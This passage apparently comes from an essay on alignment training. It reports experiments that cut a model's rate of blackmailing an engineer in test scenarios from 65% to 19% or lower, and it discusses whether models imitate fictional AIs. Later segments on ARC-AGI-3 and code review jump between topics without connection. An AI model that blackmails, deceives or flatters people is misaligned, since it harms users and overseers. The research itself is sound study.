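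The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI assistant resisted a very similar temptation, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. When they used examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant made the right decisions in both sets, so what it said about them seems to explain most of the difference.

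In a third set of examples, which did not resemble the tests, a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on this set reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, the same reduction as training on 28 times as much text about temptations like those in the tests. The model also did better in a broader audit. Most of the benefit depended on a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

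Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large enough set of these documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results are striking, but a model might produce them by learning to imitate a better character. Kutasov and colleagues think the model originally misbehaved because it took the test as the opening of a dramatic story and imitated the way AIs tend to behave in fiction. It behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Stories about admirable AIs may only have given it different fiction to draw on. Children also copy people they admire, but McDowell thinks they come to see the reasons for themselves.

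A further experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could train one model on good decisions with good reasons, and another on the same decisions with reasons that sound equally thoughtful but do not support them. In the second model's examples, an assistant might refuse to blackmail the engineer because the email would take too long to write. If both models improved equally, the tone of the examples would explain the improvement. If only the good reasons helped, and they helped most in new cases where they applied, that would be strong evidence that the model had learned something from their content.

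Lindsey is less optimistic about training in general, writing in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier result that training on cases like the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. However, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes training methods that did generalise. AI agents devised methods against ten failings, including deception and flattery, and the best ones also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This does not show that the models had learned any reasons, because a good habit can also spread widely.

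### Finding out what matters

Dreyfus would have looked at how a system copes when nobody has told it what matters. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a player into small interactive games without explaining the rules or the goal. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% with the standard setup.

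Newer models are better at this. Without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The newest models also remembered more of the bugs, but memory doesn't fully explain their results. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. The improvement is hard to explain if a sense of what matters depends on having a body and needs, because the newer models have no more of either than their predecessors.

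Reviewing code, however, is very different from finding one's footing on a riverbank. Engineers also use language models to plan robots' actions, but a robot can complete its task without showing skilled coping in Dreyfus's sense, just as a novice driver can reach her destination while still thinking about the gears.
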